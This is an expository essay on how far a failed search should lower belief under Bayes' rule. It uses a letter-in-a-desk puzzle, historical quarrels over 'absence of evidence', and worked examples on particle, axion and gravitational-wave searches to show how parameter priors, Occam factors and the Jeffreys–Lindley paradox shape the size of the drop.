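# How Far a Failed Search Lowers Belief: Null Results and the Prior

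## What a failed search can show

A null result is the outcome of a search that found no sign of what it looked for. Particle physicists, astronomers and wreck hunters all produce them, and each one is evidence about whether the thing exists. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a claim a credence, and express it as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, is the usual tool for working out how much a credence should change after a new observation. Under the rule, a null result lowers the credence that the thing exists, but the fall is large only if the search would probably have found the thing had it existed.

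### A letter in a desk

In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) describe someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is there, it is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing. Falk, Lipson and Konold ask how likely the letter is to be in the desk after one, four and seven empty drawers, and how likely it is to be in the next drawer.

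Most people get the numbers wrong, but one pre-college student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found a simple method. The student treated the letter as being in one of ten equally likely places: the eight drawers and two imaginary places outside the desk, which together represent the 20% chance that the letter is not in the desk. Each empty drawer eliminates one place. After one empty drawer, seven of the nine remaining places are drawers, so the probability that the letter is in the desk is 7/9, or 78%, and the probability that it is in the next drawer is 1/9. After four empty drawers, six places remain, four of them drawers, so the probabilities are 67% and 1/6. After seven, only one of the three remaining places is a drawer, so both probabilities are 1/3.

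So hope for the desk falls while hope for the next drawer rises. Each empty drawer removes a place from the desk's part of the list but none from outside it, so the desk's share shrinks. The next drawer is still one place, which is a bigger share of a shorter list. Arbital's *Belief revision as probability elimination*, a page from an online mathematics guide, gives the general method, which is to discard the probability that the observation rules out and scale up what remains until it adds to 100%. The student's counting works because the surviving places stay equally likely. As Falk and colleagues warn, it fails in puzzles like the Monty Hall game, where a host who knows where the prize is chooses which losing door to open.

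The chance that rises with each failure is the chance given the failures so far, and it can mislead. In a Graham Greene novel that Falk and colleagues discuss, Dr Fischer tells six party guests that five of the Christmas crackers in a barrel hold cheques for two million Swiss francs and the sixth holds a bomb. The bomb may be a hoax. Mrs Montgomery pushes to the front, reasoning that the odds will never be as good again. If the bomb is real with probability 1/2, the first guest runs a risk of 1/12. A sixth guest who has watched five safe pulls faces a risk of 1/7. But the game reaches that point only 7 times in 12, so before anyone pulls, the sixth guest's risk is 7/12 × 1/7 = 1/12, the same as for every other position.

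### The rule in odds form

Counting places works when searching a desk, but a search for a particle or a planet needs the general rule. The desk example illustrates each term in that rule.

The credence before the search that the thing exists, or here that the letter is in the desk, is the prior credence, p. It is 0.8. Odds are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. A likelihood is the probability of the observation if a given hypothesis is true. Four empty drawers have a likelihood of 1/2 if the letter is in the desk, since it would then be in the other four half the time, and a likelihood of 1 if it is elsewhere. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 1/2. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

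odds after = odds before × Bayes factor

Multiplying odds of four to one by a half gives odds of two to one, or a credence of 2/3, the same 67% as in the counting argument.

The parameter is what we would still not know about a hidden thing if we knew it existed, such as the letter's drawer number, a particle's mass or a wreck's position on the seabed. The parameter prior spreads probability over the possible values, here 1/8 for each drawer. Sensitivity is the probability that the search finds the thing if the parameter has a given value. For a careful searcher, it is 1 for an opened drawer and 0 for a closed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* similarly defines a medical test's sensitivity as the probability of a positive result in a patient who has the disease. Averaging the sensitivity over the parameter prior gives the detection chance, s, which is the probability,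 before the search, of finding the thing if it exists. For a search of four drawers, s is 1/2.

If the thing exists, then, a null result has probability 1 − s. If it does not exist, and the search never raises a false alarm, a null result is certain. So the Bayes factor is simply 1 − s, and the credence after the null result is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

With i of n drawers open, s is i/n. The credence for the desk becomes p(n − i)/(n − ip), and dividing it by the n − i closed drawers gives the chance for the next one, p/(n − ip). This chance rises as i grows because the numerator stays fixed while the denominator shrinks.

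| Empty drawers | Detection chance s | Bayes factor | Odds for the desk | Credence in the desk | Chance for the next drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1/10 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% | 1/9 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 1/6 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 1/3 |

The same formula covers a careless searcher. Someone who overlooks the letter half the time when the right drawer is open has a detection chance of only 1/4 after four drawers. The odds then fall from 4 to 3, and the credence falls to 75% instead of 67%.

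Searching for a particle of unknown mass is like searching a desk with no agreed number of drawers. The experiment's exclusion limit is the boundary of the parameter values it rules out at a stated confidence level, often 95%. How much probability lay inside that boundary depends on the parameter prior, and physicists have no equivalent of the assistant's habits to guide their choice of prior. A flat prior gives equal probability to equal intervals of mass. A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to each factor of ten, so the range from 1 to 10 counts as much as the range from 100 to 1,000. These priors can give very different values of s for the same experiment. Physicists comparing theories also use an Occam factor, which is roughly the share of a hypothesis's prior parameter range that remains compatible with new data. For the desk after four drawers, it is 4/8, the same as the Bayes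 factor.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to contradict all of this. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an 1895 quarrel among geologists. Henry Howorth had proposed that Danish pirates, not glaciers, brought some of the foreign boulders scattered over England, using them as anchors. If a great glacier had brought the boulders, he asked, where was its terminal moraine, the bank of debris that ice leaves where its advance stops? Thomas Sheppard replied that there was already a candidate for the moraine, and that the lack of one would not have disproved the ice sheet anyway. He supported the second point with the saying, which he credited to Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued the other way about a rival theory, that the sea had once covered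 the land. He wrote that such a sea should have left traces all over the country, and that the few anyone could point to looked like noise.

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in 2002 about the weapons that UN inspectors had failed to find in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, discusses both cases and shows that, read literally, the saying is false under mild conditions. The main condition is that a find is more probable if the thing exists than if it does not. The probability of no find is 1 minus the probability of a find, so a failure to find is then more probable if the thing does not exist. The Bayes factor for the failure is therefore below 1, and credence that the thing exists must drop at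 least a little.

Stephens also requires that the searcher was not already certain. In another case that Falk and colleagues work through, Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. The first five turn out to be empty, and Holmes finds the pearl when he smashes the last. Because his prior credence is 1, the empty busts cannot lower it. Each one instead raises the probability that the next bust contains the pearl, until that probability reaches 1 for the last bust. A searcher who started with even odds would have begun to doubt that any of the busts contained the pearl.

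Finally, the searcher must count all the relevant evidence. Bear tracks in the snow are evidence of a bear, but if a friend at the cabin always covers up tracks, bare snow is equally probable with or without a bear. Eva and Hartmann (2017) discuss a version of this problem in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, where the search is for an argument. Under conditions they spell out, failing to find a good argument for a claim lowers credence in it. But someone who has also found no good argument against the claim, and ignores that, has left out relevant evidence.

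None of this applies to a search that never took place. If nobody looks for bear tracks, nobody sees any, whether or not a bear came by, so the detection chance is 0, the Bayes factor is 1, and credence doesn't change. Stephens gives the case of a drug whose harmful side effects no one has looked for, where the lack of reports is no evidence, even slight, that the drug is safe. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2008) compares two imagined fossil expeditions that return empty-handed, one after completing its digging plan and the other because its truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. Only the first has produced a null result. A search that does take place also provides no evidence if it covers only places where the thing could not have been.

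### Why the possible rise and fall cancel

Before opening the first drawer, the searcher has a 10% chance of finding the letter, which would raise the credence that it is in the desk from 80% to 100%, and a 90% chance of finding the drawer empty, which would lower the credence by 2.2 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are each 2 points. If the searcher instead plans to open seven drawers before updating, there is a 70% chance of a 20-point rise and a 30% chance of a 46.7-point fall, so each weighted change is 14 points. In general, both weighted changes equal ps(1 − p), where p is the prior probability that the letter is in the desk and s is the probability that the search finds it if it is there.

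Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, derive from the rules of probability that the credence after an observation, averaged over all possible outcomes, equals the credence before it. In their example, an analyst starts with equal credence in two hypotheses, that a process succeeds exactly half the time and that its success rate could be anything. Five successes in a row raise the credence in the second hypothesis to 0.84. A sixth success, with probability 0.80, would raise it by about 0.06, and a failure, with probability 0.20, would lower it by about 0.24. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel exactly.

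Over a long fruitless search, credence falls with each empty drawer, from 80% to 78% to 75% and so on. This steady decline is consistent with the law and isn't a sign of bias. Before the searcher opens each drawer, the likely small fall in credence is balanced by the less likely but larger rise that would follow a find. In a fruitless search, only the falls occur.

The law also rules out counting both an observation and its absence as evidence for the same claim. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky 2007) cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that their judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches pretend to be good. Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, recounts that Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing in February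 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". If the lack of sabotage raised the credence in a plot, then sabotage would have had to lower it. Warren could have argued consistently that disciplined plotters would lie low, so the lack of sabotage was little evidence either way.

### How much a failure counts

Stephens's proof shows the direction of the change but, as he says, not its size, which can be tiny. If the prior credence is again 80%, a failed search with a detection chance of 1% lowers it to 79.8%, and one with a detection chance of 99% lowers it to 4%. The philosopher Elliott Sober accordingly reads the saying as a loose way of stating that absence of evidence is often very *weak* evidence of absence.

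Strevens finds that reading odd because it implies that statisticians print a slogan they know to be false on T-shirts. He suggests they mean that absence is not *objective* evidence. Suppose the expedition was looking for a fossil of an intermediate form between two species. If it finds one, the form existed, and no one needs to know how probable the find was. If it finds nothing, the weight of the failure depends on how often such animals fossilised, where they lived and whether a fossil would have ended up where the team dug. Scientists can agree that the failure is evidence against the form having existed but disagree without limit about how strong that evidence is.

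Strevens offers this as an interpretation, not as his own view, and he calls one of its results rather extreme. On this interpretation, no amount of fruitless searching would be scientific evidence against a thing's existence unless the search covered every possible place. That does seem too strong, because people often disagree about the chance of detection only within bounds. If nobody puts that chance below 0.6, everybody agrees that a failed search should lower the odds that the thing exists by a factor of at least 2.5.

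Brewer raises a different objection, using the dispute over when plate tectonics began. Certain rocks, including blueschist, may form only where plates move, and they are almost entirely missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Brewer argues that evidence that old is never highly expected, so on Sober's account its absence should count for next to nothing. Yet geologists treat the absence as evidence, and Brewer thinks they are right to, because doing so pushes them to examine their assumptions about how rocks form and survive. It is hard to see how this benefit, though a good reason to do the geology, could justify lower credence in early plate tectonics. But the argument of the geologist Robert Stern, whose work Brewer uses as the example, fits the Bayesian account well. Stern reasons that traces of plate motion survive from roughly two billion years ago and from the last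 billion years, so they should also have survived from the period in between if the plates were moving then. This is an argument that the chance of detection was high. A critic can argue that it was low because some catastrophe peculiar to the period destroyed the rocks.

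## How the prior over the parameter sets the size of the drop

The dispute over early plate tectonics depends on whether rocks that would be evidence of it would have survived. Particle physicists can often settle that sort of question, because they can calibrate a detector and calculate how likely it is to register a particle of a given mass. But they usually don't know which mass to expect. The detection chance s is the detector's sensitivity averaged over the possible masses, weighted by the prior probability of each. Two physicists who agree about the detector's sensitivity at every mass may therefore still disagree about s, and so about how far a null result should lower their credence.

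### From drawers to masses

The desk had eight drawers, and the searcher could count them. A mass can take any value in a range, so here the parameter prior is a curve, π(m). The area under the curve between two masses is the probability that the particle's mass lies between them if the particle exists, and the total area is 1. Let ε(m) be the sensitivity of the search at mass m, and cut the range into thin slices of width dm. The mass lies in a given slice with probability π(m) dm, and the search then misses the particle with probability 1 − ε(m). Adding up the slices gives the probability of a null result if the particle exists:

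∫ π(m) [1 − ε(m)] dm = 1 − ∫ π(m) ε(m) dm = 1 − s

*Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?* (Balázs, Buckley and colleagues, 2012) defines the same average for any kind of data and any number of parameters. Physicists call this average the marginal likelihood, or the evidence.

The rest of the calculation is the same as for the desk, with an integral in place of a count of drawers. Without false alarms, the Bayes factor is 1 − s, and the credence after a null result is p(1 − s)/(1 − ps). If the search would raise an alarm with probability f when there is no particle, a null result then has probability 1 − f, and the Bayes factor is (1 − s)/(1 − f). With s at 2/3 and f at 5%, the Bayes factor is 0.35 instead of 0.33. The difference is small, so the examples below ignore false alarms.

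*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) treats a special case, starting from even odds that a region of space contains alien probes. If a search of part of the region finds nothing, the credence that there are none becomes 1/(2 − fraction searched). Searching two-thirds of the region raises this credence from 50% to 75%. If the images are too coarse to show a probe, the credence stays at 50% however much space they cover.

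### One search, several priors

Suppose a physicist is 50% confident that a certain particle exists. If it does, its mass is between 10 and 10,000 GeV. (The GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is the usual unit for particle masses. A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.) A search that would have found the particle at any mass below 1,000 GeV finds nothing.

With a flat prior, s is about 0.10, because the excluded masses make up 990 of the 9,990 GeV in the range. The odds fall from 1 to 0.90 and the credence to 47%. The drop is small because nine-tenths of the range lies above 1,000 GeV, where the search excluded nothing.

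A log-uniform prior gives a probability of 1/3 to each factor of ten in the range: 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. The search has covered two of them, so the odds fall from 1 to 1/3 and the credence to 25%.

A physicist who expects the particle to be light might use a prior proportional to 1/m². The area under that curve between masses a and b is proportional to 1/a − 1/b, so the surviving share is (1/1,000 − 1/10,000)/(1/10 − 1/10,000), or 0.9%, and the credence also falls to 0.9%.

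| Parameter prior | Mass range (GeV) | Detection chance s | Bayes factor | Credence after the null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 to 10,000 | 0.099 | 0.901 | 47% |
| Log-uniform | 10 to 10,000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 25% |
| Proportional to 1/m² | 10 to 10,000 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Log-uniform | 10 to 10^19 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 47% |

The last row keeps the log-uniform prior but moves the upper end to 10^19 GeV, roughly the Planck scale, where physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong. The range now spans eighteen factors of ten, and the search has covered two of them, so the credence falls only to 47%, about the same as with the flat prior.

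*Bayesian analysis of multiple direct detection experiments* (2013), on dark-matter searches, describes the flat prior as the usual choice when researchers know a parameter's rough order of magnitude and the log-uniform prior as the usual choice when they don't. It also warns that a prior that is flat in one quantity is generally not flat in a function of that quantity. A flat prior is therefore not a neutral description of ignorance. For example, someone who uses a flat prior for the square of the mass gives the excluded region a probability of only 1%, and their credence falls from 50% to 49.7%.

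The log-uniform prior avoids this problem. Harold Jeffreys pointed out that two people who both use log-uniform priors will agree even if one takes the electron's charge as fundamental and the other takes its square. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, observes that many experimenters already talk as if they held such a prior, for instance when they call an experiment worth doing if it extends the reach by a factor of ten. He doubts that they really believe every factor of ten is equally probable. The log-uniform prior still needs endpoints (last row of the table).

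The size of the drop also depends on the prior credence p. On the log-uniform prior with the original range, the failed search divides anyone's odds by three. A credence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 27, or 3.6%. The first credence falls by 15 percentage points and the second by only 6.4, though both people have fully accounted for the same evidence. When p is very small, the denominator 1 − ps is close to 1, so the credence itself is multiplied by about 1 − s.

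### What exclusion at 95% leaves behind

Real searches can miss particles inside the region they cover. If the sensitivity below 1,000 GeV is 90% instead of 100%, s on the log-uniform prior drops from 0.67 to 0.60, and the credence after a null result rises from 25% to 29%. It rises from 47% to 48% on the flat prior and from 0.9% to 9.8% on the 1/m² prior. The 1/m² prior puts nearly all of its probability below 1,000 GeV, so most of the remaining credence comes from the chance that the search missed a particle within its range. On the flat prior, the particle is most likely too heavy for the search if it exists, so better sensitivity below 1,000 GeV would hardly change the credence.

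Physicists usually report exclusion limits at 95% confidence. For each possible mass, they calculate how often a particle of that mass would have left data as empty as theirs, and they rule the mass out if the answer is less than 5%. The 95% describes how the search would have turned out if the particle had that mass, not how confident we should be that it doesn't. Suppose a theorist is 99% sure that a particle exists with a mass of exactly 800 GeV, and a search excludes that mass at 95% confidence. If we treat the search as having had a 95% chance of detecting such a particle, the theorist's odds fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, or a credence of 83%. A colleague who started at 50% ends at 4.8%.

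Physicists treat 95% exclusions as provisional. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, note that experiments at LEP, an earlier CERN collider, excluded Higgs boson masses below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence. If the Large Hadron Collider had then found a strong signal in that region, they argue, most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery. The usual discovery standard is five standard deviations, which noise alone would reach about once in 3.5 million tries.

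When a chart excludes a thousand different masses at 95% confidence, the chance that it wrongly excludes a particle's true mass is at most 5%. The particle has only one mass, and excluding any other mass is not a mistake, so we should not expect about fifty mistakes in the chart. Grosso and colleagues contrast this with discovery, where every mass that physicists examine adds another chance for noise to look like a particle.

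Searches for the axion show how exclusion relates to credence. The axion is a hypothetical light particle that might make up dark matter. Its unknown mass fixes the radio frequency of its signal, so experimenters tune a resonant cavity slowly through a range of frequencies and look for a slight excess of power. *An improved analysis framework for axion dark matter searches* (Palken, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the prior credence at each frequency is tiny and false alarms are rare, excluding an axion at a given frequency at 90% confidence is equivalent to multiplying the credence that it is there by 0.1.

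The equivalence holds for a search that gives only a yes-or-no verdict, which leaves out how high the reading was. In an example with settings close to those of the HAYSTAC experiment, an axion would raise the measured power by 5.1 standard deviations on average, and only an excess above 3.455 counts as a possible signal. An axion would fall short of that threshold 5% of the time, so any lower reading counts as exclusion at 95%. Palken and colleagues instead use the reading itself, multiplying the credence by exp(−μ²/2 + μx) for an expected excess μ and a measured excess x. A reading of exactly zero cuts the credence in an axion at that frequency by a factor of about 440,000, while a reading just under the threshold raises it about a hundredfold. The 5% is the average factor over all the readings that count as "no".

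Palken and colleagues' method uses the measured power itself, and in a reanalysis of HAYSTAC's data it gave tighter limits at almost every frequency. It is weaker for anyone who wants a guaranteed error rate. According to *Near-exact Upper Confidence Limits for Axion Haloscopes* (2026), the group extended the equivalence to measured power without directly calibrating how often the method would exclude an axion that was really there.

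Even a sensitivity of 90% assumes that the equipment worked at all, a doubt that matters most in searches whose answer people later learned.

### Adding a second search

Suppose a second, more powerful search excludes everything up to 3,162 GeV, which is halfway from 1,000 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. Together, the two searches rule out two and a half of the log-uniform prior's three factors of ten. One-sixth of the prior survives, so the odds are 1 to 6 and the credence is 14%.

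Updating in two steps gives the same answer if the physicist updates the parameter prior along with the credence. After the first search, the credence is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If the particle exists, its mass must lie between 1,000 and 10,000 GeV, so the parameter prior now covers only that factor of ten. The second search covers half of that prior, which halves the odds to 1 to 6 and gives a credence of 14% again. A physicist who forgot to update the parameter prior would multiply the odds by 1/6 instead of 1/2 and end up at 5%, having counted the exclusion of masses below 1,000 GeV twice.

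Balázs and colleagues prove in general that the Bayes factors of successive results multiply, provided each factor takes the earlier results into account. The order of the results changes the individual factors but not their product. If the more powerful search had come first, it would have divided the odds by six, and the weaker search would have had a Bayes factor of 1, because it would have excluded nothing new. So how much an experiment lowers the odds depends on what physicists already knew.

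Repeating a search has limited value. With 90% sensitivity below 1,000 GeV, one null result lowers the credence from 50% to 28.6%, and a second, independent search of the same masses lowers it to 25.4%. Further repeats bring it closer to 25% but never below, because searches below 1,000 GeV cannot detect heavier particles.

Experimenters who multiply factors also don't have to fix the number of searches in advance. In the traditional threshold method for axions, experimenters rescan any frequency that shows excess power, and the confidence they report must account for every rescan their plan allowed, including those they didn't need to make. Palken and colleagues count only the scans that took place. This introduces no bias because, before each scan, the expected change in credence is zero, as it was for the desk.

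### The Occam factor

Bayes' rule contains a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Balázs and colleagues define the Occam factor as the probability of the data averaged over the parameter prior, divided by the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter value. In the mass example, any mass above 1,000 GeV predicts the null result with certainty, so the probability at the best fit is 1. The average over the log-uniform prior is 1/3. The Occam factor is therefore 1/3, and it accounts for the entire drop in the odds. The particle hypothesis can still explain the data, but the search has ruled out masses that held two-thirds of the prior probability.

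The same factor appears when an experiment does measure something. For a flat prior on one parameter, *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) gives it as the width of the range that fits the data divided by the width of the prior. The blog post *Ockham's Razor* (2012) retells an example about Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's law of gravity allows. Einstein's theory predicted an extra shift of 42.9 seconds of arc per century, and astronomers had measured 41.6, give or take 2.0. Some of Einstein's opponents proposed adjusting Newton's law, which could then match any shift. If the prior for the shift under the adjusted law has a width of about 50, only around 2/50 of it fits the measurement. From even odds, Einstein's theory reaches a credence of 97%, though the adjusted law could fit the data just as well.

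Physicists sometimes dismiss a theory because experiments have ruled out "large parts" of its parameter space. Balázs and colleagues point out that this phrase has no meaning in standard non-Bayesian statistics, which has no measure of how large a part is. A prior provides that measure. The search up to 1,000 GeV ruled out a tenth of the parameter space under the flat prior and 99% under the 1/m² prior.

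After a null result, the physicist is less confident that the particle exists but knows more about what its mass would be if it did. *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio $r$ and neutrino masses $m_\nu$* (Hergt, Handley and colleagues, 2021) shows how these two changes are linked. The logarithm of the averaged probability equals the average fit to the data minus the information that the data provide about the parameters. In the mass example the fit is perfect, so the odds fall by a factor of three, exactly the factor by which the prior range has shrunk.

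### Where the probability lies

Widening the prior can make the drop larger or smaller, depending on whether the added range lies within the reach of the search. In the mass example, the log-uniform prior from 10 to 10,000 GeV leaves a credence of 25% after the null result. Adding three factors of ten at the bottom, so that the prior starts at 0.01 GeV, lowers that figure to 14%, because the search now covers five of the six factors of ten. Adding them at the top instead, so that the prior runs to 10^7 GeV, raises it to 40%, because the search covers only two of the six.

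*Multi-system Bayesian constraints on the transport coefficients of QCD matter* (2020), a study of collisions between heavy nuclei, describes the Occam penalty as the volume of the prior that the data exclude. A parameter that the data provide no information about adds no penalty, however wide its prior.

Raising the upper end of the mass range has the opposite effect if the search finds a bump in the data that could be either a particle or noise. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) notes that a wider range then lowers the probability that the particle exists. The wider the range, the less prior probability there is at the mass where the bump appeared. If a theorist moves the upper end to 10^19 GeV, a null result lowers their belief in the particle less, but they need a more convincing bump to believe in it.

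### When the signal could be too weak to see

A search might miss a particle because the particle interacts too weakly to be detected, rather than because it is too heavy. The unknown parameter is then the strength of the signal, and the values the search can't detect are near zero instead of at the top of the range.

Suppose the strength is between 0.0001 and 1 in some unit, and the search would have found anything stronger than 0.01. With a flat prior, 99% of the probability was within reach, and a credence of 50% falls to 1%. With a log-uniform prior, the search covered two of the four factors of ten, or half the probability, and the credence falls to 33%. The flat prior gave the smaller drop when the mass was unknown but gives a much larger one here, because it puts most of its probability on large values, which are hard to detect for masses and easy to detect for strengths.

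Extending the range downward now makes the drop smaller and extending it upward makes the drop larger, the reverse of the earlier case. If the log-uniform prior extends down to 10^-8, three-quarters of it is out of the search's reach, and the credence falls only to 43%. If it extends up to 100, the credence falls to 25%.

Many theories of the early universe predict that it produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint imprint on the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can observe. The tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, measures the strength of those waves relative to the ripples in density that later grew into galaxies. Data from the Planck satellite show no sign of the waves. Hergt and colleagues compare the standard model of cosmology, in which r is zero, with an extension in which r can take any value up to 1. With a flat prior on r, the data favour the standard model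 by about 20 to 1, so someone who began at even odds would end with a credence of about 4% in the extension. With a log-uniform prior that starts at 10^-5, the Bayes factor for the extension is about 0.5 and the credence is 33%. If the log-uniform prior starts at 10^-10, the Bayes factor is about 0.8 and the credence is 46%.

A simple formula also reproduces the pattern. If the probability of the data falls off as exp(−r/0.06), its average over a flat prior from 0 to 1 is about 0.06. Its average over a log-uniform prior is roughly the share of the prior's factors of ten that lie below 0.06. That share is 3.8 of 5 for the prior starting at 10^-5 and 8.8 of 10 for the one starting at 10^-10, which gives Bayes factors of 0.76 and 0.88. The full computations gave 0.5 and 0.8, and their random error of about a quarter either way explains much of the difference.

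Hergt and colleagues use these results to defend log-uniform priors against the complaint that the lower end is arbitrary. Once the prior extends well below the detectable range, lowering that end further makes little difference, because the Bayes factor is already close to 1 and can't go above it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that a physicist who holds such a prior can hardly learn anything from a null result. It leaves open the choice between flat and log-uniform priors, which matters far more.

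Better data widen the gap between the Bayes factors on the different priors. *First constraints on causal sources of primordial gravitational waves* (2026) gives a limit of r below 0.033 at 95% confidence. If the probability of the new data falls exponentially as r increases, as in the simple formula, that limit corresponds to replacing 0.06 with 0.011. The Bayes factor would be about 1/90 on the flat prior and about 0.6 and 0.8 on the two log-uniform priors.

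A prior that Cousins describes as his own gives a similar split. In the 1980s, physicists looked for a decay of the long-lived neutral kaon, an unstable particle, into a muon and an electron. Earlier experiments had ruled out the decay at rates of one in 10^8 or higher, and known physics allowed it only at about one in 10^17 or less. Seeing it would have meant a new force of nature. Cousins gave that a credence of about 1%, with a likely scale for the rate close to one in 10^8. The first version of the experiment could detect rates down to about one in 10^11 and found no such decays. If his prior was roughly flat up to one in 10^8, the search ruled out all but about a thousandth of it, and his credence should have dropped from 1% to about 0.001%. If it was log-uniform from 10^-17 to 10^-8, the search ruled out three of the nine factors of ten, and his credence should have dropped only to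 0.67%.

When sensitivity depends on both mass and strength, as it often does, s must average over both. Palken and colleagues give an example with two frequencies. At the first, the search can exclude at 90% confidence an axion that interacts with light at a certain benchmark strength. At the second, it can exclude with the same confidence only an axion that interacts three times as strongly. The search would almost certainly detect an axion of twice the benchmark strength at the first frequency, but would detect it only 6% of the time at the second. If the axion is equally likely to be at either, the search excludes that strength at 53%, not the 90% that averaging the two strengths would give.

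Fowlie (2019), in *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches*, simulates how credence changes as data accumulate in a simplified version of a search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider. He assigns even odds to the particle's existence, a flat prior to its mass and a log-uniform prior to its signal strength, from a hundredth to a hundred times the predicted value. When he simulates data without a particle, credence in the particle falls steadily but very slowly. With as much data as the real search used, it typically falls from 50% to about 25%. A strong preference for no particle takes roughly 4,000 times as much data. The smallest detectable strength shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting a signal ten times weaker takes a hundred times as much data.

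Fowlie also simulates data with a Higgs boson of the predicted strength. Here too, the credence that there is *no* particle at first rises, to about 60%, then falls rapidly towards zero. The early data are too sparse to reveal the particle but sufficient to rule out much stronger signals, which had some of the prior probability. A null result can therefore correctly lower credence in something that exists.

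### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The share of the prior that a null result removes also counts against the hypothesis when an experiment does find something. Suppose a new force has an unknown strength, and the null hypothesis is that the strength is zero. An experiment measures it with an error of σ and gets a value z standard deviations above zero. The null hypothesis makes this measurement less probable than the best-fitting strength does, by a factor of exp(−z²/2). But the rival hypothesis spreads its prior over some width τ, and only a share of about σ/τ lies near the measured value. Cousins gives the resulting Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis, up to a constant that depends on the shape of the prior:

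(τ/σ) × exp(−z²/2)

If z is 0, the measurement is a null result, and the Bayes factor is τ/σ, the inverse of the Occam factor. If z is 3, the exponential is 0.011. With a prior ten times as wide as the measurement error, the Bayes factor is then 0.11, and the data favour the new force by about 9 to 1. With a prior 10,000 times as wide, it is 111, and the same result favours *no* force by 111 to 1. A conventional significance test doesn't depend on τ. For z = 3, its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no force, is about 1 in 740 with either prior.

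This disagreement is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. However small a p-value is, a sufficiently precise experiment that yields it will favour the null hypothesis. Jeffreys noticed this effect in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. Maurice Bartlett soon pointed out that Lindley had left out the width of the prior, and that including it makes the size of this effect much more arbitrary.

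The two methods don't contradict each other. In a very precise experiment, a measured strength of three standard deviations is tiny. That result would be unlikely if there were no force, but also unlikely if the force could have had any strength up to 10,000 times the error. The p-value reflects only how unlikely the result is without a force, whereas the Bayes factor compares the two probabilities. *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026), on recent measurements of dark energy, finds clear consensus only that the paradox arises mostly because the two approaches are used to answer different questions.

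A large enough prior width τ can outweigh very strong evidence. The cosmological constant is a term in Einstein's equations that makes the expansion of the universe speed up. *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017) gives an example in which the measured value is 14 standard deviations above zero, and with an ordinary prior the data favour a non-zero constant by about 10^42 to 1. But some theoretical arguments allow values up to 10^120. With a flat prior that wide, the same data favour a constant of exactly zero, and the measured value would have to be about 23 standard deviations above zero to reverse this. That conclusion is absurd, which is a reason to reject the prior.

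A logarithmic prior largely removes the dependence on precision, because it gives small strengths as much probability as large ones. In his simulated searches, Fowlie finds the paradox when he uses a flat prior on the signal strength or one centred on the predicted value. With a log-uniform prior, he finds only a mild dependence on the amount of data. Narrowing the prior also avoids the paradox. *Limitations of Bayesian Evidence Applied to Cosmology* (2008) shows that data consistent with zero favour the null hypothesis only when the prior is much wider than the measurement error. Shrinking the prior to about the size of the error brings the Bayes factor back to 1. But this makes the prior depend on the experiment, so a theorist could keep any particle viable after any null result by always expecting a signal just below the current limit.

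*The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) shows that changing only the scale of the prior can change which hypothesis the same data favour. This cannot happen with a null result in a search without false alarms, because the Bayes factor is 1 − s, which is never above 1 whatever the prior. People with different priors can therefore disagree about how much their credence should fall, but not about the direction.

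### Priors with no end

A flat prior over all masses from 10 GeV upwards doesn't avoid the problem of choosing an upper endpoint, because the area under it is infinite and no scaling can make it 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Approaching it as a limit doesn't help, because the credence after a null result then no longer depends on how good the search was. As the upper end of a flat prior on mass goes to infinity, s goes to zero, and the credence stays at 50% even after a search that covers a million GeV. With a flat prior on signal strength, s goes to 1 in the same limit, and the credence falls to zero after any null result, even from a very poor search.

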